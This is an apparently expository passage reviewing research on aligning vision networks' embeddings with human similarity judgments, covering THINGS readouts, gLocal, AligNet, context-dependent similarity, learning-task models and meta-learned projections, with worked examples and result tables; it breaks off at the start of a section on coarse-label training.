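A map that works on new THINGS objects could still be specific to the THINGS photographs or to the odd-one-out task. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore applied the W they had fitted to THINGS, unchanged, to the two multi-arrangement datasets of 118 and 144 images. They measured the match with human similarity judgments using representational similarity analysis.

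The map substantially improved the correlation on both datasets, even though the images, participants and task were all new. This is much better than what Peterson and colleagues found when they applied weights learned on one category to another. THINGS covers many kinds of objects, so W had to capture differences between categories as well as within them.

Networks that matched people better before the transformation usually did so afterwards too. The rank correlation between the scores before and after was 0.75 for the 118 images, 0.52 for the 144 images and 0.77 for the THINGS choices. After the transformation, the image-text networks and ViT-G/14 scored highest on all three datasets. On the arrangement datasets, as on THINGS, the loss and the training data mattered, while architecture and size made little difference.

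### Concepts that networks predict well and badly

Overall accuracy does not show which properties of objects a network misses. To find out, Muttenthaler and colleagues kept only the triplets that VICE predicts correctly, so that a perfect score was possible. They then assigned each triplet to one of VICE's 45 dimensions, the one on which the two paired objects had the highest combined value. For example, a triplet in which people pair a cat with a dog would probably count towards the animal dimension.

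Before probing, the networks' ranking varied by dimension. Image-text networks did well on animals, where ImageNet classifiers did worst, but were among the worst on vehicles. A network can therefore do well overall and still organise some kinds of objects quite differently from people.

Linear probing made the ranking of networks more consistent across dimensions. Image-text networks and ViT-G/14 performed best on almost every dimension, and AlexNet and the EfficientNets, a family of convolutional classifiers, performed worst. The lead was largest for sports-related and royal objects. ImageNet networks did better on a few dimensions, including outdoor objects and powdery substances.

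On triplets for which VICE predicts very consistent human answers, ImageNet classifiers and self-supervised networks chose wrongly 10% to 30% of the time without any fitting, while the image-text networks and ViT-G/14 made almost no errors. Some image-text networks still have lower overall zero-shot accuracy than ordinary ImageNet classifiers, so they must be less accurate than those classifiers on triplets where human answers vary more.

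The researchers also used ridge regression to predict each VICE dimension from the embeddings. For most networks, ordinary R² was above 0.7 on the dimensions that matter most for human choices and declined for less important ones. Similarities computed from the predicted dimensions gave slightly higher odd-one-out accuracy than the readouts, probably because VICE had already learned from judgments of the test images.

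The regression fits each dimension separately, so common properties such as being an animal don't affect how well it fits rare ones, as they can when a single penalty applies to the whole of W. The weaker results for rare properties could mean that the embeddings contain less information about them, or that too few objects have those properties to fit the regression well. The regressions for all the networks used the same objects, and image-text networks did much better on sports-related ones, so missing information is probably at least part of the reason for the ImageNet networks' weaker results.

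## Using the fitted readout to retrain networks: gLocal, AligNet and a context-dependent readout

A readout fitted to THINGS also predicts similarity judgments of other images, so it might be useful for more than evaluation. Researchers have used such readouts to improve a network's embeddings for classification and to generate training data for whole networks.

### Why a map fitted to THINGS can harm other tasks

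The THINGS similarity task used one photograph per concept, so no triplet contains two photographs of the same concept. Fitting a linear map by minimizing the negative log-likelihood (NLL) therefore does little to preserve fine differences between similar images, and the usual penalty, λ‖W‖², favors removing them.

Suppose two photographs of terriers have embeddings (1, 1) and (1, 0.8), and a photograph of a poodle has (1, −1). The first feature marks animals and the second separates the breeds. If the second feature never helps predict a THINGS choice, the penalty shrinks its weight to zero. All three photographs then have the embedding (1, 0), and no classifier can tell the breeds apart.

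In *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, Muttenthaler and colleagues measured this kind of damage with few-shot learning, in which a linear classifier learns new categories from only a few labelled images, in this case five per category. For a CLIP transformer (ViT-L/14), a map with the usual penalty raised accuracy on THINGS from 46.7% to 60.1% but lowered average few-shot accuracy from 67.7% to 47.6%. A linear classifier could undo any invertible map if it had enough data, but with so few images and a penalty on its own weights, it probably cannot make much use of features that the map has shrunk almost to nothing.

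### The gLocal transform

The gLocal (global-local) transform from the same paper is meant to keep the benefit and avoid the damage. It maps each embedding x to Wx + b, where b is a constant vector, and differs from the usual readout in two ways.

The first is that the penalty pulls W towards a multiple of the identity matrix I instead of towards zero. For a multiple m, the penalty is

‖W − mI‖² = Σ (off-diagonal entries)² + Σ (W_jj − m)²

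The best m is the average of the diagonal entries. If W = mI and b = 0, every dot product is multiplied by m², which has the same effect as changing the temperature. Anything the human choices do not constrain therefore tends to stay as it was in the original network.

The second difference is an extra loss that protects each image's near neighbours. For each ImageNet image i, the researchers convert its cosine similarities to all the other images into probabilities:

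p_ij = exp(cos(xᵢ, xⱼ) / τ) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(cos(xᵢ, x_k) / τ)

They compute q_ij in the same way from the transformed embeddings. For N images, the local loss is

L_local = −[1 / (N(N − 1))] Σᵢ Σ_{j≠i} p_ij ln q_ij

This has the same form as the expected NLL, with the network's original neighbour probabilities in place of the human choice frequencies. It is lowest when the map leaves those probabilities unchanged. In the dog example with τ = 0.5, the first terrier's neighbour probabilities are 0.88 for the other terrier and 0.12 for the poodle. Removing the second feature makes both 0.5, which raises that image's cross-entropy from 0.37 to 0.69.

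The full objective is

(1 − α) × NLL + α × L_local + λ‖W − mI‖²

where α sets the balance between matching people and preserving neighbours. The researchers chose α and λ by how well the map predicted human choices, not by performance on the other tasks.

Most of the protection seems to come from the new penalty, which shrinks W towards the identity instead of zero. This change raised the share of ImageNet validation images that kept their nearest neighbour from 12.2% to 73.7%, and adding the local loss raised it to 76.3%.

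The researchers also tested anomaly detection, in which a detector is given training images from one category and must identify images from outside it. The detector scores each new image by its average distance from the five nearest training images. The results below give the probability that an image from outside the category scores higher than one from inside it, so chance is 50%.

| CLIP network | Measure | Original | Usual penalty | gLocal |
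|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | THINGS | 52.8% | 59.9% | 59.9% |
| | Few-shot | 53.1% | 41.2% | 55.0% |
| | Anomaly detection | 89.7% | 90.8% | 91.5% |
| ViT-L/14 | THINGS | 46.7% | 60.1% | 60.1% |
| | Few-shot | 67.7% | 47.6% | 69.9% |
| | Anomaly detection | 90.2% | 92.8% | 95.2% |
| ViT-L/14, trained on LAION-2B | THINGS | 47.5% | 60.5% | 60.4% |
| | Few-shot | 71.1% | 50.7% | 72.3% |
| | Anomaly detection | 94.8% | 93.1% | 96.7% |

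The map with the usual penalty harmed few-shot learning in all three networks but anomaly detection in only one. The gLocal map improved performance on both tasks in all three. Its few-shot gains were largest for broad categories. On Entity-13, which groups ImageNet categories into 13 broad ones and tests on subcategories absent from training, the first ViT-L/14's accuracy rose from 65.3% to 71.9%. On a set of textures, it rose only from 62.8% to 63.3%.

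Four ImageNet classifiers did not benefit consistently. ResNet-50 improved by ten points on Entity-13, but its few-shot accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 48.0% to 44.8%, and its anomaly detection on CIFAR-10, another set of small images, fell from 94.7% to 89.7%. Muttenthaler and colleagues suggest that these networks may not represent the concepts people use to organise objects, in which case a linear map could not recover them.

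For each CLIP network, the two maps have almost the same accuracy on THINGS, but their few-shot accuracies differ by 14 to 22 points. The THINGS choices therefore leave much of W undetermined, and a high score on THINGS gives little information about the parts of the embedding that those choices do not test.

### Soft targets for a teacher

AligNet, from the paper that introduced the Levels data, changes the network's weights, whereas the gLocal transform leaves them frozen. Lampinen and Greff (2025) explain in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* that large networks trained directly on the THINGS choices quickly overfit such a small set of images and forget earlier skills. When Muttenthaler and colleagues trained two networks this way, almost every training setting made the networks worse at classifying ImageNet images from one example per category.

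They therefore used the THINGS data only to fit a readout on a frozen teacher network, which then labelled a much larger set of images. The teacher was SigLIP-So400m, an image-text network similar to CLIP. The readout raised the teacher's accuracy on THINGS from 44.2% to 61.7%.

This readout also has the form Wx + b. The constant b does more than shift the embeddings. Expanding the dot product of two transformed images gives

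(Wxᵢ + b) · (Wxⱼ + b) = Wxᵢ · Wxⱼ + uᵢ + uⱼ + b · b

where uᵢ = b · Wxᵢ. The last term is the same for every pair, so it cancels in the softmax. At T = 1, the probability that k is the odd one out is then proportional to exp(Wxᵢ · Wxⱼ − u_k). Each image thus has its own tendency to be the odd one out, whatever the other two images are.

The readout learns from soft targets, which are probabilities for all three choices. VICE, the embedding fitted directly to human choices, supplies them, because most THINGS triplets have only one recorded answer. If p is VICE's distribution for a triplet and q is the readout's, the loss is the average over triplets of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

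Σ p ln(p/q) = −Σ p ln q + Σ p ln p

If p gives one choice a probability of 1, the second term is zero and the first is −ln q for that choice, so the KL divergence equals the NLL of a single answer. For any other p, the first term is the expected NLL of an answer drawn from p, and the second does not depend on the readout. Minimising the KL divergence is therefore equivalent to minimising the NLL on an unlimited number of answers to each triplet, distributed as VICE predicts.

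The gradients show the practical benefit. Suppose 67% of people choose c, 20% choose b and 13% choose a, and that the readout gives each choice one third. With soft targets, a gradient step changes the three corresponding similarities in proportion to

0.67 − 0.333 = 0.337, 0.20 − 0.333 = −0.133, 0.13 − 0.333 = −0.203

With a single answer as the target, the changes are 0.667 for the recorded choice and −0.333 for the other two. If the recorded participant chose a, the step moves the prediction away from most people's choices. If VICE's probabilities are accurate, the single-answer steps average to the soft-target step over many participants, so soft targets remove this noise.

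As in gLocal, the penalty pulls W towards a multiple of the identity, but there is no local loss. On the Levels data, readouts fitted this way did at least as well as gLocal at predicting people's choices and how much they disagreed. The local loss may therefore be unnecessary when the targets are soft.

### Training whole networks

Muttenthaler and colleagues applied the teacher's readout to about 1.28 million ImageNet images and grouped the results into 500 clusters. They built ten million triplets, each with two images from one cluster and one from another, and recorded the teacher's probabilities for each triplet. Random triplets mostly contain three unrelated images, and training on them led to consistently lower one-shot accuracy.

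Each student network learned to match these probabilities by minimising

KL(teacher's probabilities from student's) + λ‖θ − θ*‖²

where θ is the full set of the student's weights and θ* is their values before this training. The second term does for the whole network what shrinkage towards the identity does for a linear map.

The seven students were vision transformers with different training objectives. ViT-S, ViT-B and ViT-L, which differ in size, had learned to classify ImageNet images. DINOv1 and DINOv2 had learned by self-distillation, SigLIP by matching images with text, and CapPa by writing captions. Their zero-shot accuracies on THINGS ranged from 34.8% to 51.2% before AligNet training and from 59.4% to 62.5% afterward. Because all the students learned from the same teacher, a retrained network's score is poor evidence about its original objective.

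### Results by level of abstraction

The Levels data test whether the students learned more than broad categories. These are their accuracies before and after AligNet training:

| Network | Coarse | Fine-grained | Class boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 40.1% → 67.1% | 51.3% → 58.9% | 92.2% → 93.8% |
| ViT-B | 36.1% → 67.7% | 46.0% → 60.0% | 88.7% → 94.0% |
| ViT-L | 35.5% → 68.6% | 40.8% → 59.5% | 93.7% → 94.2% |
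| CapPa | 43.0% → 66.1% | 49.4% → 60.2% | 70.4% → 93.1% |
| DINOv1 | 52.4% → 65.7% | 62.9% → 62.9% | 90.1% → 94.0% |
| DINOv2 | 57.4% → 68.6% | 57.7% → 62.2% | 89.7% → 93.5% |
| SigLIP | 46.9% → 68.5% | 53.4% → 60.9% | 82.0% → 93.8% |
| Human-to-human reliability | 61.9% | 65.9% | 89.2% |

The average gain is 23 points on coarse triplets, 9 on fine-grained ones and 7 on class-boundary ones. Coarse triplets most resemble random THINGS triplets, so one would expect the largest gain there. The fine-grained gain is more surprising, because the human data contain few comparisons within a category.

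A linear readout on the frozen student accounts for some of these gains, depending on the network. On coarse triplets, it brought SigLIP to 68.2% and CapPa to 66.7%, about the same as full AligNet training, but it brought the three ImageNet classifiers to only 41% to 46%. SigLIP and CapPa evidently already contained the information needed for coarse judgments, while the classifiers either lacked it or held it in a form this readout could not recover. On fine-grained triplets, the readout lowered the accuracy of five of the seven networks, even though its penalty was meant to preserve fine detail.

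Students also learned from the teacher's own knowledge, which did not come from the human choices. To measure this effect separately, Muttenthaler and colleagues trained students on a teacher without the human-fitted readout. On coarse triplets, ViT-B still rose from 36.1% to 56.2%, almost two thirds of its full gain, but SigLIP rose only from 46.9% to 51.7%, and DINOv2 fell from 57.4% to 49.4%. Human judgments therefore mattered much more for some networks than for others. They mattered least for class-boundary triplets, which have two images from one category and one from another, much like the triplets used for training. Every student reached at least 88% on these without human judgments.

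The same comparison matters for the claim that human similarity judgments make networks better at other tasks. AligNet training improved one-shot classification in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset, but most of that improvement also appeared with the unaligned teacher. Adding the human-fitted readout gave a smaller but statistically significant further improvement.

### Scoring above human reliability

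After AligNet training, every student network scores above human-to-human reliability on coarse and class-boundary triplets. The networks only have to match the majority answer, so this does not mean that they predict a person's choices better than other people do.

Suppose five people judge a triplet, and three choose the canoe, one the dog and one the cart. A network that chooses the canoe agrees with the majority and scores 100%. The leave-one-out calculation of reliability compares each person with the most popular answer among the other four. The three who chose the canoe agree with that answer and the other two do not, so reliability is 60%. If the researchers compared the network with each person separately, it would also score 60%.

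Retraining also made the networks' uncertainty more like people's. People take longer over triplets on which they disagree, so Muttenthaler and colleagues correlated response times with the entropy of each network's choice probabilities. On coarse triplets, the rank correlations ranged from −0.01 to 0.18 before retraining and from 0.48 to 0.51 after it. These correlations are better evidence about the probabilities than accuracy is, but they do not show whether the probabilities are too high or too low overall.

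### A similarity function that depends on context

AligNet still gives each pair of images a single similarity, regardless of which other images are shown. Born and colleagues let that similarity depend on another image, the context. In each ImageNet-HSJ trial, the participant picks the two images most like a central image, leaving six unchosen. Born and colleagues turn the trial into six triplets, each containing the two chosen images and one of the unchosen ones. They treat the unchosen image as the odd one out and the central image as the context.

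Their model first transforms each embedding and scales it to length 1:

x̃ᵢ = (Wxᵢ + b) / ‖Wxᵢ + b‖

The similarity of images i and j in context c is then

s(i, j | c) = x̃ᵢᵀ A_c x̃ⱼ, with A_c = B_cᵀB_c

A linear layer computes the matrix B_c from the context image's embedding. If A_c were the identity, this would be ordinary cosine similarity.

Here is an invented version of one of their examples. Suppose the features are "animal" and "vehicle", and a dog is (1, 0), a canoe is (0, 1) and a horse-drawn cart is (0.6, 0.8). With A_c = I, the cart's similarity is 0.8 to the canoe and 0.6 to the dog, so the dog is the odd one out. If a picture of a deer leads to a matrix A_c that doubles the animal feature's weight and halves the vehicle feature's, the cart's similarity becomes 0.4 to the canoe and 1.2 to the dog, so the canoe is the odd one out.

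The researchers minimise

NLL + λ₁‖W − I‖² + λ₂ × average of ‖A_c − I‖²

The last term is meant to keep the similarities close to cosine similarity, but it can do so only partly. The embeddings have 768 entries and B_c has at most 32 rows, so A_c ignores at least 736 directions and ‖A_c − I‖² cannot fall below 736.

These are the accuracies on new trials, for three original networks and the versions trained on AligNet:

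| Network | No readout | Fixed readout | Context-dependent | Gain over fixed, in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 53.6% | 59.0% | 65.7% | 6.7 | 11.2% |
| DINOv2, AligNet | 57.7% | 59.8% | 68.7% | 8.9 | 14.9% |
| SigLIP | 47.1% | 58.2% | 68.2% | 10.0 | 17.4% |
| SigLIP, AligNet | 57.1% | 59.5% | 68.5% | 9.0 | 15.0% |
| ViT | 38.6% | 46.0% | 53.9% | 7.9 | 17.1% |
| ViT, AligNet | 57.9% | 58.5% | 67.2% | 8.7 | 14.8% |

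Born and colleagues describe the improvement as up to 15%. This is a relative gain, and it fits the AligNet versions, but two of the original networks gained about 17%. The gains are between 7 and 10 percentage points. Their separate statistical analysis gives slightly different gains for some networks, between 7.9 and 9.2 points, all clearly above zero.

The gain does not measure how much context changes the similarity of two images. Participants chose the images most like the central one, so the central image largely determines the right answer, but the fixed readout does not take it as input. A model with a fixed similarity function could do well by finding the image least similar to the central one. In the example, if the deer is (1, 0), its dot products with the dog, the cart and the canoe are 1, 0.6 and 0, so the canoe is again the odd one out.

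The context-dependent model can learn this strategy. If one row of B_c is the context's embedding c and the other rows are zero, the similarity becomes

s(i, j | c) = (c · x̃ᵢ)(c · x̃ⱼ)

When these dot products are positive, the most similar pair is the two images closest to the context. Born and colleagues do not test a model that uses the central image with a fixed similarity function, so we cannot tell how much of the gain comes from flexible similarities and how much from using the image that participants were asked to match.

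A readout that ignores the context can be wrong even when the network's embeddings contain everything needed to predict the choice. Suppose everyone picks the canoe when the context is a deer and the dog when it is a ship, and that the two contexts are equally common. A readout that ignores the context does best by giving each choice a probability of one half. Its accuracy is 50% and its NLL is ln 2 = 0.693, whereas a readout that used the context could have an NLL close to zero with the same embeddings.

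In the THINGS task, the only context on the screen is the triplet itself. SPoSE's results suggest that ignoring this context reduces accuracy only slightly on random triplets, but it could reduce accuracy much more on triplets chosen so that the third image changes which features people compare.

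## Likelihoods for each participant: learning tasks and meta-learned projections

In a learning task, people use feedback to learn which features matter. For example, a person who earns points for choosing metallic objects has to discover that metal matters and ignore the pictures' other features. Researchers can give a simple learning algorithm a network's embeddings of the pictures and the same feedback, then check how well it predicts the person's choices.

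In *Language Aligned Visual Representations Predict Human Behavior in Naturalistic Learning Tasks*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2023) ran two experiments of this kind with THINGS photographs. The preprint compares 48 networks, including some trained only on text. The revised version, *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks*, compares 86.

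### Learning categories and rewards

In the first experiment, 91 people saw 120 images, one at a time, and gave each to one of two dinosaurs that liked different gifts. After each choice, they learned whether it was correct. In the second, 82 people chose between two images on each of 60 trials and then saw how many points each image was worth. Each trial used new images, so people could not succeed by memorising answers.

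The hidden rule always came from one dimension of the 49-dimensional SPoSE embedding, such as how metallic an object is. In the category task, images above the median on that dimension belonged to one dinosaur and the rest to the other. In the reward task, the researchers rescaled the dimension to run from 0 to 100 points. People did better than chance from the seventh trial of the category task and the sixth trial of the reward task. These results exclude 7 people from the first experiment and 17 from the second, mostly because they scored below 50%.

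### From feedback to a predicted choice

Before each trial of the category task, the researchers fit a logistic regression to the images and correct answers the participant has already seen. It gives a new image x a probability of belonging to category 1:

p = 1 / [1 + exp(−β · x)]

The weights β minimise the NLL of the correct categories plus α‖β‖². The researchers choose α to maximise the learner's success at the task, not its resemblance to the participant. A second regression then converts the learner's probability into a probability that the participant will choose category 1.

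For the reward task, a Bayesian linear regression estimates how many points each image is worth. Leaving aside any general preference for one side, the probability that participant s chooses the right-hand image is

P(right) = 1 / [1 + exp(−b_s × (estimated reward on the right − estimated reward on the left))]

The slope b_s works like 1/T in the softmax. If the learner predicts that the right-hand image is worth 20 points more, a participant with a slope of 0.1 chooses it 88% of the time, and one with a slope of 0.02 only 60% of the time.

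Only this last step uses the participants' choices. The weights on the embedding, which can number in the thousands, are learned from the feedback. A linear probe on THINGS fits hundreds of thousands of weights to human choices, so it can do much more to correct an embedding that does not match people well.

### The lead of the CLIP networks

The researchers score each choice with a model fitted to the other trials. Guessing costs ln 2 = 0.693 per choice, which adds up to 7,569 over the 10,920 choices in the category task and 3,410 over the 4,920 in the reward task. Dividing the preprint's NLLs by these totals gives McFadden's R², the proportion by which a model reduces the NLL of guessing:

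| Embedding | Category NLL | Category R² | Reward NLL | Reward R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 6,557 | 0.134 | 2,893 | 0.152 |
| CLIP, ResNet-101 | 6,802 | 0.101 | 2,910 | 0.147 |
| ViT-H/14, trained on labels | 6,746 | 0.109 | 3,019 | 0.115 |
| SPoSE, the source of the rules | 6,976 | 0.078 | 3,026 | 0.113 |
| Universal Sentence Encoder, text only | 7,081 | 0.065 | 3,040 | 0.109 |
| DINO | 7,106 | 0.061 | 3,095 | 0.093 |
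| ResNet-50, trained on labels | 7,059 | 0.067 | 3,245 | 0.049 |
| SimCLR | 7,136 | 0.057 | 3,333 | 0.023 |

Even the best of these values, an R² of 0.134, is low. It corresponds to an average NLL of 0.600, which a model would get by giving every actual choice a probability of 55%. Each participant saw a different sequence of images, so there are no repeated answers from which to estimate the lowest achievable NLL.

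All six CLIP networks and ViT-H/14 predicted people better than SPoSE did in both tasks, even though SPoSE contains the rules that people were learning. Demircan and colleagues suggest that the odd-one-out judgments behind SPoSE require coarser distinctions than the learning tasks do, and they take CLIP's success as evidence that language shapes how people represent objects.

Another possible explanation is that SPoSE has one row per concept, while the experiments used randomly selected photographs of each concept. A wooden chair and a steel chair therefore have the same value on SPoSE's metal dimension. A participant who sees the steel chair may reasonably judge it to be metallic, and a CLIP embedding can reflect this because it is computed from the photograph.

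CLIP's advantage also depends on the learner. When the researchers reduced each embedding to 49 principal components, SPoSE predicted people best in both tasks, and ViT-L/14's R² on categories fell from 0.134 to 0.029. If each embedding is paired with the best of the preprint's three learners for that embedding, ViT-L/14 still leads SPoSE, by 0.134 to 0.092 on categories and 0.152 to 0.130 on rewards.

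### Captions, training images and size

As in the THINGS comparison, CLIP's lead could come from its captions or from its larger collection of training images. The revised version includes a fairer comparison, between networks trained with CLIP's loss and SimCLR's loss on the same dataset. Any difference between these networks cannot come from the number or variety of images, but it could still come from the information in the captions or the way each loss arranges the images.

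Across the networks in the revised version, the match with human choices correlated with the number of parameters (0.48) and the number of training images (0.52). These two factors are hard to separate because developers tend to train their largest networks on the most data.

The preprint's scores allow a rough comparison of model sizes within families of image classifiers. R² rose with each increase in size across four versions of ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, from 0.032 to 0.059 on categories and from 0.076 to 0.087 on rewards. But ResNets did not improve consistently with depth. On rewards, R² was 0.094 with 18 layers and 0.039 with 152. The gap narrows to 0.074 versus 0.055 when each embedding has only 49 components, so the deeper networks' longer embeddings may be harder to learn from.

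A cleaner test would train networks that differ in one factor at a time. *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and DINOv3* (Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues, 2026) varies the model, the length of training and the images separately, but compares the networks with brain activity instead of choices.

### Why size might matter here but not in the THINGS probes

Muttenthaler and colleagues found no relationship between the number of parameters and accuracy on THINGS. One possible reason for the different result is the amount of data available for fitting. In ridge regression with n examples, the penalty multiplies the weight along a principal component by

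nv / (nv + α)

where v is the variance of the embeddings along that component. Suppose that α = 20 and the learner has seen 20 images. A component with a variance of 10 keeps 91% of its weight, but one with a variance of 0.1 keeps only 9%. After a few trials, the learner can therefore use a property only if it accounts for a lot of the variation in the embedding.

A probe fitted to 433,000 THINGS triplets has enough data to pick up weaker components too. If larger networks make useful properties more prominent without adding much new information, they would have an advantage in the learning tasks but little or none after probing.

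Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and some of the THINGS results seem to go against it. The zero-shot accuracy of CLIP's convolutional networks fell as they got larger, which suggests that the properties people use became less prominent in the networks' raw similarities. But the learners here first put every feature on the same scale, which might remove that disadvantage.

The tasks also differ in the distinctions they test. In the reward task, participants can be asked which of two foods or two tools has more of a property, while a random THINGS triplet seldom contains three objects of the same kind. Finally, the two studies used different collections of networks, and a few very large image-text networks could strongly affect the correlation with size.

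### Networks already trained to match people

One might expect networks trained on human data to do especially well on these tasks. The preprint includes six "harmonized" classifiers, which their developers had trained to rely on the parts of an image that people consider important. Three of them have the same architecture as an ordinary classifier in the comparison:

| Architecture | Category R², ordinary | Category R², harmonized | Reward R², ordinary | Reward R², harmonized |
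|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.067 | 0.008 | 0.049 | 0.026 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.041 | 0.009 | 0.061 | 0.035 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.032 | 0.017 | 0.076 | 0.055 |

The harmonized version did worse every time. Aligning a network with where people look for evidence of an object's category evidently does not make its embedding better for learning the object's other properties. The revised version of the paper also reports mixed results for human-aligned networks.

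Other tasks show similar trade-offs. *When does perceptual alignment benefit vision representations* reports that aligning networks with human similarity judgments improved counting, segmentation and depth estimation but made the networks worse at classifying natural images.

### A projection learned without human choices

Demircan and colleagues (2026) ask why human similarity judgments have the structure they do. They propose that people's representations have to support tasks people can't foresee, so these representations should make new distinctions easy to learn. They test this with meta-learning, which trains a model on many tasks so that it can learn a new one from a few examples.

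The learning tasks come from a sparse autoencoder applied to a CLIP network. The autoencoder re-expresses the network's embeddings as a much longer list of features, most of them zero for any one image. Many of the features correspond to recognisable concepts, such as fabric items or small animals. For each feature, the task is to predict whether an image activates it and how strongly. There are 7,251 training tasks and 118,287 training images, and none of the images appear in the later comparisons with people.

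In each episode, a small transformer processes 120 images in sequence, about half of which activate the chosen feature. At each step, it receives the current image's embedding and the correct answer for the previous image, then predicts the answer for the current one. The feature changes between episodes, so the transformer has to infer it from feedback, much as people did in the category task.

A linear layer multiplies each embedding by a matrix M before passing the result to the transformer. After training, the researchers discard the transformer, keep M, and measure the similarity between two images as cos(Mxᵢ, Mxⱼ).

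This M has the same form as a full readout, but no human choice influences it. It changes which images are close together and which properties a simple learner finds first, without adding information to the frozen embedding.

Demircan and colleagues apply the method separately to four frozen networks: CLIP and SigLIP2, which were trained on images and text; DINOv3, trained by self-distillation; and MAE, trained by masked autoencoding.

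### A temperature for each participant

To predict odd-one-out choices, the researchers applied a softmax to the cosine similarities, with a separate temperature T_s for each participant s. They fit the temperatures by five-fold cross-validation. THINGS participants made about 380 choices each on average, which is plenty of data for fitting one temperature per participant.

Separate temperatures help because some people answer more consistently than others. Suppose that in every triplet, the most similar pair has a similarity 0.3 higher than each of the other two. One participant chooses that pair 90% of the time and another only 50% of the time, and both split their remaining choices evenly. The best temperatures are 0.10 for the first and 0.43 for the second, which give an average NLL of 0.717 and an R² of 0.35. The best shared temperature is 0.19, which gives an average NLL of 0.819 and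 an R² of 0.25.

Accuracy is 70% in both cases, so the higher R² comes from accounting for how predictable each person is, not from a better embedding. Comparing an R² from this study with one based on a shared temperature would therefore be misleading. Comparing the original and projected embeddings is fair, since both use a separate temperature for each participant.

### Protected exceedance probability

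The researchers compare the two embeddings using protected exceedance probability (PXP), a statistic that allows the better model to differ from person to person. The first model best describes some share of the population, and the second best describes the rest. The exceedance probability (EP) is the probability, given the data, that a given model's share is larger than any other's.

Chance could produce an apparent difference between the shares. As the MBB team's *Bayesian model selection for group studies*, a guide to a statistics toolbox, explains, PXP corrects for this:

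PXP = (1 − BOR) × EP + BOR / K

BOR, the Bayesian omnibus risk, is the probability that all the shares are equal, and K is the number of models. When two models are certain to be equally common, BOR is 1 and each model has a PXP of 0.5.

Summing NLL across participants can favor a different model than PXP does. Suppose that the projected embedding's total NLL is 10 points lower than the original's for 70 of 100 people and 40 points higher for the other 30. Summed over everyone, the original embedding's NLL is 500 points lower, but the projected embedding has a PXP of about 0.999 because it is better for most people. PXP can therefore be useful when a few unusual participants would otherwise decide the result. *Testing covariance models for MEG source reconstruction of hippocampal activity*, a brain-imaging study, uses it to distinguish models with small but consistent improvements from those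 with large but erratic ones.

PXP can also be high when the model is better for only a small majority of participants. If each person's choices clearly favoured one of the two embeddings, a 52% majority among the 12,340 THINGS participants would be enough for a PXP above 0.99. If the projected embedding were better for everyone, PXP would be about the same whether that embedding lowered each person's NLL by 10 points or by 100.

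### Results for the four networks

These are the PXPs for the projected embedding against the original. The learning tasks use the data from the 2023 preprint.

| Test | SigLIP2 | MAE | DINOv3 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| THINGS | >0.99 | >0.99 | >0.99 | >0.99 |
| Levels, coarse | >0.99 | >0.99 | >0.99 | >0.99 |
| Levels, fine-grained | >0.99 | >0.99 | >0.99 | 0.62 |
| Levels, class boundary | >0.99 | >0.99 | >0.99 | >0.99 |
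| Category learning | 0.94 | >0.99 | >0.99 | >0.99 |
| Reward learning | 0.55 | ≥0.99 | ≥0.99 | 0.51 |

Demircan and colleagues plot the R² values as bars without printing the numbers, so the printed results show how consistently the projection helped, but not how large the gains were or which of the four networks predicted people best.

The benefit of the projection is clearest for similarity judgments. SigLIP2 and CLIP show no sign of improvement in reward learning. CLIP networks already did best on that task in the earlier study, so the projection may have had less to improve.

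The gains for MAE and DINOv3 are hard to attribute to meta-learning alone, because the tasks came from CLIP. Training on these tasks makes M emphasise whatever MAE and DINOv3 encode about the concepts CLIP represents, which CLIP learned partly from captions. The researchers acknowledge that their tasks inherit the biases of the network used to create them. This objection applies less to the results for CLIP itself, since the tasks came from the same layer as the embedding that M transforms.

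### The multitask control

Training on thousands of meaningful tasks might improve a model even if it doesn't have to learn new tasks from feedback. To check this, the researchers trained a multitask model on the same tasks. It also passes each embedding through a linear layer, but it has a separate output, or head, for each task, so it doesn't have to infer the task.

The meta-learned projection predicted participants' choices better in most comparisons. The exceptions were fine-grained triplets for MAE and CLIP, and reward learning for MAE and SigLIP2. Demircan and colleagues conclude that the gains come from learning to learn and not from exposure to the tasks.

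However, the multitask model is an imperfect control, because its training loss does not determine the similarities that the researchers test. The model computes each answer from h · (Mx), where h holds the weights of one head. Doubling one row of M and halving the matching entry in every head leaves all the answers the same but changes the cosine similarities between images. Training constrains the meta-learner's similarities more, because the meta-learner normalises each projected embedding before using it. Its advantage could partly reflect this difference.

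The researchers also tried building the training tasks from the CLIP network's raw activations, which mix several concepts, instead of the autoencoder's features. In another version, they used features from an earlier layer, which correspond more to textures and parts of objects. Both changes usually made the projection worse at predicting people's responses. But these versions had only 768 and 499 training tasks, compared with 7,251 in the main one, which could explain some of the decline.

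### Comparison with a readout fitted to people

Maps fitted to THINGS, such as gLocal and the readouts of Avitan and Golan, show how well a network's embedding can predict human similarity judgments once it has been weighted using human data. The meta-learned projection tests whether the need to learn new tasks shapes those judgments. If it does, training a network to learn new tasks should bring it closer to human judgments, even though the training uses none of them.

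Because M is learned without human choices, it cannot fit chance details of the THINGS sample, and there is no need to hold out objects. The same M is also used for every human dataset, whereas a readout fitted to THINGS may suit THINGS better than other data. However, M is not the linear map that best predicts human choices, so a poor score after projection would not show that a network lacks the relevant information.

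Demircan and colleagues compare M with the original embedding and with projections from other kinds of training, but not with a map fitted to human choices. To find out how much of the benefit of human data they can get from M, researchers would need to score both maps by NLL on the same held-out choices, with temperatures fitted the same way.

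## Comparing training objectives without a fitted readout: coarse labels, projection heads and language models

A training objective affects both what information an embedding contains and how much each property counts in the network's raw similarities. A linear readout fitted to human choices can reweight these properties but cannot add missing information. Several recent studies compare networks without fitting a readout, so their rankings reflect both effects and can differ from rankings obtained with a fitted readout.

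### Training on a few broad classes

Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *An extremely coarse feedback signal is sufficient for learning human-aligned visual representations*, asked how detailed a network's training labels need to be. They trained networks from scratch on the same ImageNet photographs, sorted into 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 broad classes or into the usual 1,000. Within each architecture, only the labels and the size of the output layer changed, so the comparison is cleaner than most comparisons of downloaded networks.

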